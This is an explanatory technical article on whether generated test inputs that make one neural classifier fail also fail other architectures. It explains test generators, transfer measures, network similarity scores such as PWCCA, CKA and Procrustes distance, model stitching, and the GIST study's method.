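# Whether generated inputs that make one classifier fail also fail other architectures, and whether model similarity predicts it

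## Generated tests, failures and what it means for them to transfer

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. One classifier might assign a small photograph "cat", "boat" or one of eight other labels, and another might label a film review "positive" or "negative". Software engineers look for a classifier's errors with test generators, which are programs that create inputs meant to cause them. A test generator usually targets one model at a time, but its inputs may also cause errors in other models, including ones with quite different designs. Researchers have tried to predict when this will happen from scores that compare two networks' internal activations or outputs on the same inputs.

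### Classifiers and their architectures

The classifiers in this field are mostly neural networks. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them over many labelled examples until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The last layer holds one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. The architecture is the network's design, including the number of layers and the connections between them, but not its weights. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting points, or training seeds, produces two different models, often with nearly the same accuracy but not with exactly the same errors.

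A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across an image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, and at each position the network computes how well the pixels match the filter's pattern. The weights stay the same at every position, so a whisker produces the same number on the left of the picture as on the right. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, and pooling steps merge neighbouring values, so a neuron deep in the network depends on a large part of the image. A final pooling layer condenses the result into one list of numbers, and the classifier head, a small last part of the network, computes the scores from that list. VGG16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. ResNets, another common design, add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it.

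A transformer splits its input into pieces, which are words or parts of words for a sentence and square patches for an image. In each layer, every piece takes in a weighted mixture of the other pieces, with weights that the network computes for each input. This operation, called attention, lets the last word of a sentence affect the first within a single layer, whereas a CNN's first layer combines only close neighbours. BERT, a text transformer, adds a special marker at the start of the sentence, and the classifier head computes its scores from the final activations at that marker. Broad classes of architecture such as CNNs and transformers are called families. Because these two families process images so differently, they might fail on different images, and experiments are needed to check whether they do.

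### How test generators work

A failure is an input whose predicted label differs from its correct label. A newly generated input has not yet been labelled, so test generators start from an input with a known label, change it slightly and assume that the label still holds. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that a classifier also labels inputs that belong to none of its classes. For example, a classifier of animal pictures, when given a picture of a car, will return the name of an animal without raising an error. Riccio and Tonella therefore count an input as valid only if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

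Early test generators changed pixels directly. DeepXplore, for instance, puts a small patch of random pixels on an image or changes its brightness. Many later tools do this by fuzzing, a loop borrowed from software testing. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) uses a version of this loop that picks an image the classifier labels correctly, applies fog, blur or a change of contrast, and checks whether the label changes. It also measures which internal activations the new image triggers, and uses that to steer the search towards behaviour that earlier images missed. Much of the evidence on transfer comes from security researchers, who make similar images, often with changes too small to notice, and call them adversarial examples.

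Other test generators use a generative model, which learns what training images look like and makes new ones from a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents an image in compressed form. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random latent vectors into images alongside a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images step by step, and can then produce a new image starting from noise. The tester changes the latent vector and the generative model produces the pixels, so a small change may alter the pose, style or colour of the whole object.

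To steer such a search, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a simple quantity:

fitness = score of the expected label − highest score of any other label

An image of a 9 with a score of 0.70 for "9" and 0.20 for "4" has a fitness of 0.50. The program keeps the latent vectors with the lowest fitness, then recombines and perturbs them. It stops once the fitness falls below zero, which means another label scores higher than the expected one.

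For text, a generator swaps words or adds letters until the classifier makes a mistake, such as labelling a favourable review "negative". The edits must not change the review's meaning. In *GIST*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) applied a method called TFAdjusted to film reviews. TFAdjusted restricts its edits to preserve grammar and meaning, so only a small share of reviews yield a test.

### Why testers want to reuse tests

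All these programs query the model repeatedly while they search, which takes time. On a computer with a modest graphics card, Tambon and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 to 8,000 seconds per image classifier to make 1,000 tests by fuzzing, and 12,000 to 14,000 seconds per text classifier to make about 400 edited reviews. Larger images take far longer. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) ran the fuzzer DeepHunter, which took about 2 seconds per image on small greyscale digits. It took 1,080 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, with a larger network. At that rate, making 1,000 tests one after another would take twelve and a half days. Run time also depends on the coverage measure that guides the search. In the experiments of Vekariya and colleagues, a fuzzing run took 128 minutes on average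 with the fastest measure and more than two days with the slowest.

Testers must repeat this work for every new model, even one that differs from the last only in its training seed. Running a finished test takes one pass through the network and requires access only to the outputs, whereas many generators also need the internal activations. Generated tests can also be used for retraining. When Vekariya and colleagues retrained their classifiers on generated failures, accuracy on other generated images rose by 77.5 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 points. The gain was on images with the same kinds of distortion, so it doesn't show that the classifiers became more reliable in general. But it does explain why a tester would want to find the failures of the particular model being tested. If a test set made for another model misses those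 failures, it makes the tested model look more reliable than it is.

### Four meanings of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four different things. The most common is failure transfer, in which an input made for one model (the source model) also fails on another (the target model). Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) use the term this way in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. The rate of failure transfer depends on which examples are counted. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, divides by all the adversarial examples made on the source model, including the unsuccessful ones. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeed on the source model and 20 of those 50 also fail on the target. The rate is 20% if one divides by all attempts and 40% if one divides by only the successful ones.

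Whether failures transfer also depends on which model the inputs were made for. In the same comparison, adversarial examples made on VGG16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, another CNN, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG16. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) reports a similar difference outside the usual benchmarks. Altered images made for one model caused failures on a second 29.8% of the time, compared with 16.6% in the opposite direction. A similarity score that is the same in both directions cannot predict both rates.

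Under a stricter definition, a failure transfers only if both models give the same wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) measures how often this happens among the images that both models get wrong. Its experiments used 1,000 possible labels, so two models picking wrong labels at random would almost never agree, but different models tended to make the same mistake.

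Tambon and colleagues focus less on single inputs than on what a test set reveals as a whole. If a classifier labels a thousand pictures of dogs "cat" for the same reason, a tester has found only one fault. They therefore group failures into fault types, which are clusters of similar failures that they assume share one cause. A test set made for the target model would reveal certain fault types, and fault-type transfer is the share of those that the borrowed test set also reveals.

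Their other measure, coverage transfer, is based on neuron coverage, the extent to which a test set exercises the range of the target's internal activations. The version used here, k-multisection coverage, takes the range between each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data and divides it into k equal sections. If a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and k is 5, an activation of 3.1 covers the section from 2 to 4. Coverage transfer is the share of the sections covered by a purpose-made test set that the borrowed failures also cover. Tambon and colleagues measured fault types partly because it is disputed whether covering more sections makes for a better test.

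An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. A generator makes 100 inputs for model A, and A mislabels all of them. Model B mislabels 40 of the 100, giving the same wrong label as A in 30 of those cases. A second test set, generated directly for B, produces failures that fall into 10 fault types and cover 200 sections. Most of the 40 transferred failures are cats that B labels "dog", and all 40 together fall into 2 of the 10 fault types and cover 120 of the 200 sections.

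| What carries over from A to B | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The failure | 40 of 100 inputs | 40% |
| The wrong label | 30 of 40 shared failures | 75% |
| The fault types | 2 of 10 types | 20% |
| The covered activations | 120 of 200 sections | 60% |

Now suppose a different generator makes another 100 inputs for A. Only 10 of them fail on B, but those 10 cover 8 of the 10 fault types. Failure transfer drops from 40% to 10%, while fault-type transfer rises from 20% to 80%. An attacker would want the original inputs, and a tester would want the new ones. A similarity score might predict one of these percentages well and the other badly, so a claim that "similarity predicts transfer" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of transfer was measured.

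### Three explanations for a shared failure

When an input fails on both A and B, the two networks may well have learned something in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the best-known argument for this. Training data contain brittle patterns, which help to predict the label but can be disturbed by a tiny change to the image. Classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns, and an input that exploits one of them will then fail on every model that relies on it in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the space of adversarial changes that work against a model and found that two different models shared a significant part of it. They also constructed cases in which transfer does not occur, so the overlap isn't inevitable. If similarity between models explains transfer, inputs should transfer more often between similar models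 than between dissimilar ones.

But the input may be hard for every model. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog will cause errors in otherwise dissimilar classifiers. Some generators search for near-ambiguous images on purpose. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) describes boundary testing as a search for images whose leading labels have almost equal scores. Those scores come from one classifier, so whether such an image is also ambiguous for other models has to be tested. An experiment with only A and B therefore can't show whether an input fails on both because the models are similar or because the input is hard. It needs a third model, C, that resembles neither. If inputs that fail on A also fail on C as often as on B, the similarity of A and B explains little.

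The remaining possible explanation for a failure is that the input no longer matches its original label. Suppose a generator starts from a handwritten 5 and bends the strokes until the classifier returns "6". If a person would now also read a 6, the classifier is right, and the recorded failure is an error in the test. Riccio and Tonella found that people often no longer gave valid generated images their original label. Trying to produce more failures may worsen the problem, since Mzoughi and colleagues found that generators that caused more failures tended to produce less natural images. Generative models add to the risk because they can change the whole object. They are now also used in attacks across architecture families, such as *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which transfers altered images from CNNs to vision transformers.

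Lost labels are especially troublesome because they can look like strong evidence that classifiers are similar. Every competent classifier will return "6" for the redrawn digit, so the input "fails" on all of them with the same wrong label. Better classifiers will agree more closely. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) hints at this problem, noting that the adversarial examples that transfer most strongly sometimes look more meaningful to people. Comparing networks can't rule this out, so somebody has to show the images to people who don't know the intended label and ask them what they see.

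## How the similarity of two trained networks is measured

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 scores for how similar two networks are and sorts them into two groups. Representational scores compare the internal activations of two networks on the same inputs, and functional scores compare their outputs. Tambon and colleagues didn't know in advance which kind of similarity would matter for transfer, so for GIST they picked three widely used scores from each group. The representational scores are projection-weighted canonical correlation (PWCCA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. The functional scores are the difference in accuracy, the rate of disagreement and the J-divergence.

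### One row per input

Comparing the activations of two networks is difficult because their neurons don't correspond. The twelfth neuron in a layer of VGG16 has no natural counterpart in a ResNet, and two networks with the same architecture but different training seeds may learn similar features in a different order. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons, so one list of activations can't simply be subtracted from the other.

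All three representational scores avoid this problem in the same way. One runs the same inputs through both networks, picks a layer in each, and records its activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. With 1,000 images, both tables have 1,000 rows, but a layer of 512 neurons gives 512 columns and a layer of 64 neurons gives 64. Row 7 still describes the same image in both tables. One can therefore compare how the columns vary across the images, or how the rows relate to one another, without pairing up neurons. One usually subtracts each column's mean first, so that only variation between inputs counts.

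Two toy networks and four pictures illustrate the scores. Network X has one neuron, which outputs 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Network Y has the same neuron and a second one, which outputs 1 for a white coat and −1 for a black coat.

| Picture | Species neuron (X and Y) | Colour neuron (Y only) |
|---|---|---|
| White cat | 1 | 1 |
| Black cat | 1 | −1 |
| White dog | −1 | 1 |
| Black dog | −1 | −1 |

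Each network's classifier head uses only the species neuron, so both networks assign the same label to any given picture. Every column already has a mean of zero.

Comparing two networks requires choosing which layers to compare. Tambon and colleagues used the last layer before the classifier head, because it is the only layer before the head that does a comparable job in every architecture. In a CNN, this is the final pooling layer, and in a text transformer, it is the last activations at the special token. In earlier layers of a CNN, each filter produces a grid of activations for every image, so one has to treat each position as a separate column or average over the grid.

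### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from the 1930s. It starts with a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns, and adjusts the weights until the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

ρ₁ = the largest possible correlation between Xw and Yv

Here w and v are the two lists of weights. CCA then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, with correlation ρ₂. This continues until the narrower layer has no directions left, so a layer of 512 neurons and a layer of 64 have at most 64 correlations, each between 0 and 1. Their mean is the simplest CCA score. In the toy example, X has only one neuron, so there is only one correlation. The score is 1 because Y's species neuron matches X's neuron perfectly.

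The mean gives every direction equal importance. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found a problem with this when they followed networks through training. They compared each layer with its own final state and saw that many of the correlations kept changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. Those directions were probably noise that the network didn't need. They therefore replaced the mean with a weighted mean, the projection-weighted score:

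PWCCA(X, Y) = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

αᵢ = |hᵢ · x₁| + |hᵢ · x₂| + …

In the second line, x₁, x₂ and so on are X's columns, and hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of those columns, scaled to length 1. A direction gets a large weight if many of X's neurons vary strongly along it. PWCCA ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the representations match perfectly.

Morcos and colleagues then used the score to compare small groups of CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. Some groups learned the true labels and others learned randomly shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, networks in the first set were considerably more similar to each other than networks in the second. So the score reflects something about what networks have learned, at least in this comparison.

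PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) can differ because the weights come only from the first argument. Suppose network V has the species and colour neurons, while network W has the species neuron and one that gives 3 if the animal faces left and −3 if it faces right. If only the white cat and the black dog face left, direction is uncorrelated with both species and colour. The correlations are then 1 between the species neurons and 0 between colour and direction. Species and colour have equal weight in V, so PWCCA(V, W) is 0.5. Direction has three times the weight of species in W, so PWCCA(W, V) is 0.25.

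Plain CCA doesn't change if one reorders a layer's neurons, shifts them, stretches some of them, or mixes them in any way that a further mixing could undo. There is a good argument for ignoring all this. If a neuron's activation becomes ten times larger and the next layer's weight on it becomes ten times smaller, the network's output stays the same. PWCCA keeps part of this property. Remixing Y's neurons has no effect on PWCCA(X, Y), but stretching or rotating X's neurons changes the weights. (To rotate a set of activations is to turn all the points they describe together, keeping the distances between them.)

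Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, raised two objections to scores that ignore so much. The first is that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can usually reproduce any pattern, so every such layer gets the same score. In the toy example, three independent neurons would match X perfectly after centring, whatever they had learned. This need not be a problem in practice. Tambon and colleagues, for example, compared their image classifiers on 50,000 training pictures, far more than the number of neurons in the final pooling layer.

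Their other objection is that a similarity score shouldn't discard the scale of activations if separately trained networks share it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to this scale and learns fastest along directions with a lot of variation. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to end up with similar directions of greatest variation.

### Centred kernel alignment

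Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as an alternative to matching columns. For each network, CKA first measures how similar each pair of inputs looks by taking the dot product of their rows (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). This gives two tables of the same size, one per network, with a row and a column for each input. CKA then treats each table as one long list and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Neuroscientists have long compared brain recordings in a similar way.

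For columns with a mean of zero, the calculation reduces to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of the matrix YᵀX is the product of the activations of one neuron from Y and one neuron from X, summed over the inputs. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the toy example, YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. XᵀX is the single number 4, so its norm is 4. YᵀY has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66) ≈ 0.71.

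Tambon and colleagues print a slightly different formula. They subtract the fraction from 1, which turns the similarity into a distance. They also square both norms in the denominator, so comparing X with itself would give a similarity of 16 / (16 × 16), or 0.06, instead of 1. The squares are probably a misprint. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) has the same denominator. The version above, from Kornblith and colleagues, is the standard one.

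CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It stays the same when a network's neurons are rotated, reordered, shifted, or all multiplied by the same number. Unlike CCA, it changes when only some neurons are stretched. If Y's colour neuron gives 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, YᵀY has 4 and 36 on its diagonal and a norm of 36.2, so CKA drops to 16 / (4 × 36.2) = 0.11. PWCCA remains 1. The agreement between the labels also remains 1, because Y's head still depends only on species.

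CKA falls so far because Y now groups the pictures mainly by colour, even though its head ignores colour. In X, the white cat has a dot product of 1 with the black cat and −1 with the white dog. In Y, after the change, these values are −8 and 8.

Multiplying the colour neuron by k makes CKA in this example equal to 1/√(1 + k⁴). Shrinking the neuron to a third of its size raises CKA to 0.99, almost what it would be without the neuron. Kornblith and colleagues show that, in general, CKA resembles CCA with each network's directions weighted by how much its activations vary along them. This weighting makes sense if directions with more variation matter more. But a classifier head can put a large weight on a neuron whose activations vary little, so a feature that barely affects CKA may decide the label.

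### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

Another approach is to rotate X's activations until they fit Y's as closely as possible, and measure what is left over:

smallest ‖XQ − Y‖² over all rotations Q = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Q may also include reflections, and the norm with the star is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. If one layer is narrower, one can add columns of zeros to it without changing the right-hand side. Klabunde and colleagues take the square root of this quantity, but Tambon and colleagues do not.

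This score is a distance, so 0 means that the two sets of activations are identical after rotation. In the toy example it is 4, and it rises to 36 when the colour neuron's activations are tripled. Each value equals the sum of the colour neuron's squared activations, which is the part of Y that no rotation of X can reproduce.

Raw distances grow with the size of the activations, so Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, centre each table and divide it by its Frobenius norm. The distance then lies between 0 and 2. Shifting the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it, so it is unaffected by the same changes as CKA. On this scale the toy networks are 0.59 apart, or 1.37 with the larger colour neuron.

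The two scores still differ in their sensitivity to a weak feature. With the colour neuron at a third of its original size, the normalised distance is 0.10 out of a maximum of 2, while CKA is above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. CKA is less sensitive because it squares the singular values before adding them, which gives more weight to the strongest shared directions.

### Comparing outputs

Functional scores are simpler because each output column stands for a fixed class, such as "cat", so the columns of two classifiers can be matched by class. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a score that ignores column order could treat a network that is certain of "cat" as equivalent to one that is certain of "dog". All three functional scores below also work without access to the inside of either network.

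The accuracy difference is the gap between the shares of inputs that the two classifiers label correctly:

accuracy difference = |accuracy of A − accuracy of B|

The difference in accuracy between two classifiers ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on which inputs they get wrong. If A mislabels 10 pictures out of 100 and B mislabels 10 different ones, the difference is 0, although they have no mistakes in common.

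Disagreement is the share of inputs to which the two classifiers give different labels:

disagreement = inputs with different labels / all inputs

This measure is 20% in the example just given. It also ranges from 0 to 1 and can be computed without the correct labels. It doesn't account for how confident each classifier is or which of the two is right.

The error rates of two classifiers limit how often they can disagree. Their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. For very accurate models, these limits can be close together. Tambon and colleagues compared their models on training data, of which two of their CNNs, PreResNet20 and DenseNet100bc, mislabel on average 3.92% and 0.22%. Models with those error rates must disagree on between 3.70% and 4.14% of the data, so measuring their disagreement adds almost nothing to the accuracy difference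 of 3.70 points. Klabunde and colleagues list several corrections, such as rescaling disagreement between its lowest and highest possible values. Cohen's kappa instead corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and error consistency applies that idea to whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same inputs.

The J-divergence also takes confidence into account. One first converts each classifier's scores for an input into probabilities that add up to 1. If A's probabilities are p and B's are q, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

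KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

with one term per label. This generally gives a different result with p and q swapped, so the J-divergence averages both versions, and then averages over all inputs:

J(A, B) = average over inputs of ½ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

The J-divergence is 0 if all the probabilities match, and it has no upper limit. Suppose classifier A gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "dog" 10%, while classifier B gives them 60% and 40%. Both return "cat", so they don't disagree, but the J-divergence for this picture is 0.27 (using natural logarithms). If A instead gives "cat" 51% and B gives it 49%, they return different labels, but the J-divergence is only 0.0008. Two classifiers could therefore look similar by how often their labels agree and dissimilar by J-divergence, or the reverse.

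### Six scores for the same two networks

In the toy example, the classifier head can also change while the activations stay the same. Suppose Y's colour neuron has its original size, but Y's head now uses colour instead of species and returns "cat" for anything white. Y then mislabels the black cat and the white dog. The table compares this version with the earlier ones, assuming that each head gives its chosen label a probability of 90%.

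| Score | Range and value for a perfect match | Original Y | Colour neuron × 3 | Head reads colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0 to 1; match = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 0 to 1; match = 1 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0 to 2; match = 0 | 0.59 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy difference | 0 to 1; match = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disagreement | 0 to 1; match = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| J-divergence | 0 upwards; match = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

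Enlarging the colour neuron makes the networks look very different by CKA and the Procrustes distance, though it changes no labels. Changing the head alters half of Y's labels but none of the representational scores. PWCCA is 1 throughout because here it reflects only that Y contains everything X contains. All these values are correct, but the scores measure different things, so a claim that two networks are similar needs to specify the score.

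Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one generally can't expect representational and functional scores to correlate. They do accept that if two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the head explains the difference, as it does here. The converse doesn't hold, because two networks can produce the same outputs from quite different activations.

The scores also depend on the inputs. If a tester had only the white cat and the black dog, species and colour would coincide, and X and the colour-reading version of Y would match perfectly on all six scores. Only a black cat or a white dog would reveal the difference. This matters for predicting transfer because a tester computes the scores on ordinary data, whereas test generators look for unusual inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high functional similarity may just reflect easy inputs, and that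 inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences.

Transfer also often differs by direction, but five of these scores are the same in both directions. Only PWCCA can differ, and some researchers average its two values, as Kornblith and colleagues did in their tests. The raw values also have no fixed meaning. Disagreement of 5% may be low on a difficult task with many labels and high on an easy one with two. Klabunde and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance between unrelated random activations increases with the number of neurons. Checking whether more similar pairs share more failures is therefore safer than choosing a threshold for calling two networks similar.

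### Model stitching

Model stitching tests similarity more directly but takes more compute. It connects the early layers of one trained network (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver) through a small new layer. If the combined network still classifies well, the receiver can evidently use what the sender computes. The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy relative to the receiver's.

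Only the new layer is trained, and it has to be simple, or it could learn to do the classification itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) therefore uses a single linear layer. For CNNs, this layer mixes the filters' outputs in the same way at every position of the image, and for transformers it mixes the features of every piece of the input in the same way. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes and networks with different architectures.

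In the toy example, a stitching layer could connect Y's neurons to X's head by keeping species and dropping colour, and the size of the colour neuron would make no difference. Connecting X's neurons to Y's head may not work. If Y's head uses colour, no stitching layer can recover it from X's species neuron, and the stitched network would match Y's labels on only two of the four pictures. Stitching can therefore give different results in the two directions. It also requires a separate training run for each direction and each choice of layers.

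But a good result doesn't prove that the representations match. Hernandez and colleagues found that small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy even at layers that were far apart, provided the sender's layer came later in its network than the receiver's. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a stricter check by stitching networks to themselves. Any sensible score should rate each layer as most similar to itself, but when they trained the stitching layer to classify well, this happened for only 64% of layers in a ResNet and 24% in a small vision transformer.

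They think the new layer learns to produce activations that would not normally occur in the receiver but that still lead it to the right label. When they instead fitted the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations and measured the remaining error, the problem went away and every layer was most similar to itself. Fitting the layer this way also takes less compute, because it requires a single least-squares calculation instead of a training run.

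## The GIST study: how it tests whether generated test sets carry over

Tambon and colleagues designed GIST (Generated Inputs Sets Transferability) for a tester who has several classifiers, each with its own generated test set, and has just trained another. GIST lets the tester reuse existing test sets rather than run the generator again. It uses a similarity score to choose the sets that seem most likely to reveal the new model's failures, and the researchers spend much of the study testing whether any of six such scores is good enough for this.

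### The transfer problem

Suppose a tester has n source models, R₁ to Rₙ, which all learned the same task, and one generator has produced a test set for each, T₁ to Tₙ. The target model O learned the same task but has no test set. Running the generator on O would produce some test set T_O. GIST looks for the source test set that comes closest to T_O in a chosen respect, called the property:

best choice = the Tᵢ with the highest property(Tᵢ, T_O)

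The property could be the share of T_O's fault types that Tᵢ also reveals, or anything else measurable on a test set. But T_O doesn't exist, and making it would defeat the purpose. The tester therefore needs a proxy that rises and falls with the property but requires only the models and their training data. Tambon and colleagues propose the similarity between Rᵢ and O. They reason that if two models have learned much the same things, the same generator should produce similar tests for both.

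They name *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by Zhi and colleagues, as the work closest to theirs. A "seed" here is an ordinary input from which a fuzzer starts, not a training seed. Zhi and colleagues showed that their strategy for choosing good starting inputs could transfer between two models with different training seeds or different architectures. They worked only with images and fuzzing, and measured failures and activation-based coverage. They wanted to check that coverage held up on the new model. GIST is meant to avoid generating tests again for the new model, and it adds a way to choose which model's test set to reuse.

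### The offline and online phases

In the offline phase, the tester finds out whether a similarity score predicts the property. Every source model already has a test set, so any of them can stand in for the new model:

1. Pick one source model and pretend that it is the target.
2. For each of the other source models, measure how much of the property its test set recovers on the stand-in.
3. Compute the similarity between each of those models and the stand-in.
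4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of numbers.
5. Repeat with the next source model as the stand-in.

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of source models and asks whether the one more similar to the stand-in also recovers more of the property:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Suppose models A, B, C and D, in order of decreasing similarity, recover 40%, 45%, 30% and 20%. The rankings by similarity and by percentage recovered agree on five of the six pairs of models and disagree only on A and B, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

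A score is usable if the correlation is strong enough for enough of the stand-ins, but there is no fixed pass mark. The tester may try several scores and keep the best. The tester must do this once for each generator, because a score that works for fuzzed images may not work for edited text.

In the online phase, the tester computes the chosen score between the new model and every source model, ranks the source models by it, and runs the test sets of the top-ranked ones on the new model. The simplest rule uses only the test set of the most similar model. Tambon and colleagues also tried two rules for combining several test sets. "Overall best first" takes the most similar models whatever their architecture, so all of them could be VGG16s with different training seeds. "Each best first" takes only the most similar model of each architecture, in the hope that different architectures reveal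 different faults.

One weakness is that the study also used nearly every target model in the selection experiments to determine which score worked best. In real use, the new model's test set could not influence that choice. The only target not used to choose the score was PreResNet1202, which needs about ten times as much computation as the largest ResNet in the main experiments.

### Fault types as clusters

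Measuring fault-type coverage requires sorting failures by cause, but a network's failures can't be traced to a faulty line of code. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) grouped failures into clusters to approximate their causes. They passed every image that a classifier had mislabelled through a copy of VGG16 trained on ImageNet and recorded 512 activations from a late layer. They then added the correct and predicted labels, which helps separate dogs labelled "cat" from dogs labelled "horse".

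Points in 514 dimensions are so spread out that groups are hard to tell apart. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore used UMAP, which shortens each list of numbers while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. They then ran HDBSCAN, which treats each dense region of points as a cluster, sets aside isolated points as noise, and doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, about 3,600 mislabelled images gave 177 clusters.

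Tambon and colleagues made two changes. They took the activations from the target model itself instead of a separate VGG16, because they wanted to know which failures are alike for the model being tested. This also makes the method work for text, where no standard network for extracting features exists. And they clustered generated tests instead of ordinary data. For each target, they pooled its own test set with those of all the source models, kept the borrowed inputs that failed on the target, and clustered everything together. Two test sets then reveal the same fault type if both have failures in the same cluster:

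fault-type coverage = fault types revealed by both T_R and T_O / fault types revealed by T_O

Here T_R is the borrowed test set. If the target's own tests reveal 20 fault types and the borrowed set reveals 7 of them, coverage is 7/20, or 35%. If the borrowed set also reveals three fault types that the target's own tests miss, coverage is still 35%. Coverage therefore measures how well borrowing replaces a run of the generator, not what share of all the target's faults the borrowed tests find.

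Tambon and colleagues don't report how many of the first run's fault types a second run of the generator on the same target would recover. Without that comparison, the 35% from another architecture is hard to judge. It would be impressive if a second run recovered only half of the fault types, but poor if it recovered nearly all of them.

The number of fault types also depends on settings such as HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size. Tambon and colleagues tuned these by hand, using two standard scores for how compact and well separated the clusters are. Both scores range from −1 to 1, and the clusterings scored between about 0.4 and 0.8, with those of GAN images scoring lowest.

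### Overlap in neuron coverage

For the other property, which uses k-multisection coverage, Tambon and colleagues monitored the neurons in the last layer before the classifier head. They recorded which of each neuron's k sections the target's own tests cover and which the borrowed failures cover, and computed the overlap:

neuron-coverage overlap = sections covered by both T_R and T_O / sections covered by T_O

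The counts on the right are sums over all the monitored neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons with five sections each. The target's own tests cover sections 1, 2 and 4 of the first neuron and sections 2 and 3 of the second, five in total. The borrowed failures cover sections 2, 4 and 5 of the first neuron and section 3 of the second. The two sets share three sections, so the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. Section 5 of the first neuron doesn't count because the target's own tests don't cover it.

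Both properties come from the same layer as the representational similarity scores, but they are computed on generated tests instead of training data. A failure that starts in an early layer influences the properties only through its effect on this last layer.

Adding failures to a borrowed set can never lower either property, so a source model whose tests make the target fail more often will tend to score higher on both, even if those failures are no more varied. Tambon and colleagues don't report failure rates alongside the two properties. If similar models turn out to have better test sets, we can't tell whether that's because the sets cause more failures or more kinds of failure.

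### Models, data and generators

The image classifiers were five CNNs trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images: VGG16, VGG19, PreResNet20, PreResNet110 and DenseNet100bc. The PreResNets are variants of ResNet, and in a DenseNet each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block. Their average accuracies on the 10,000 test images ranged from 89.8% to 93.1%.

The text classifiers were five transformers trained on 8,530 short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA-small and XLNet. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. The five models' accuracy on test reviews ranged from 82.4% to 87.5%.

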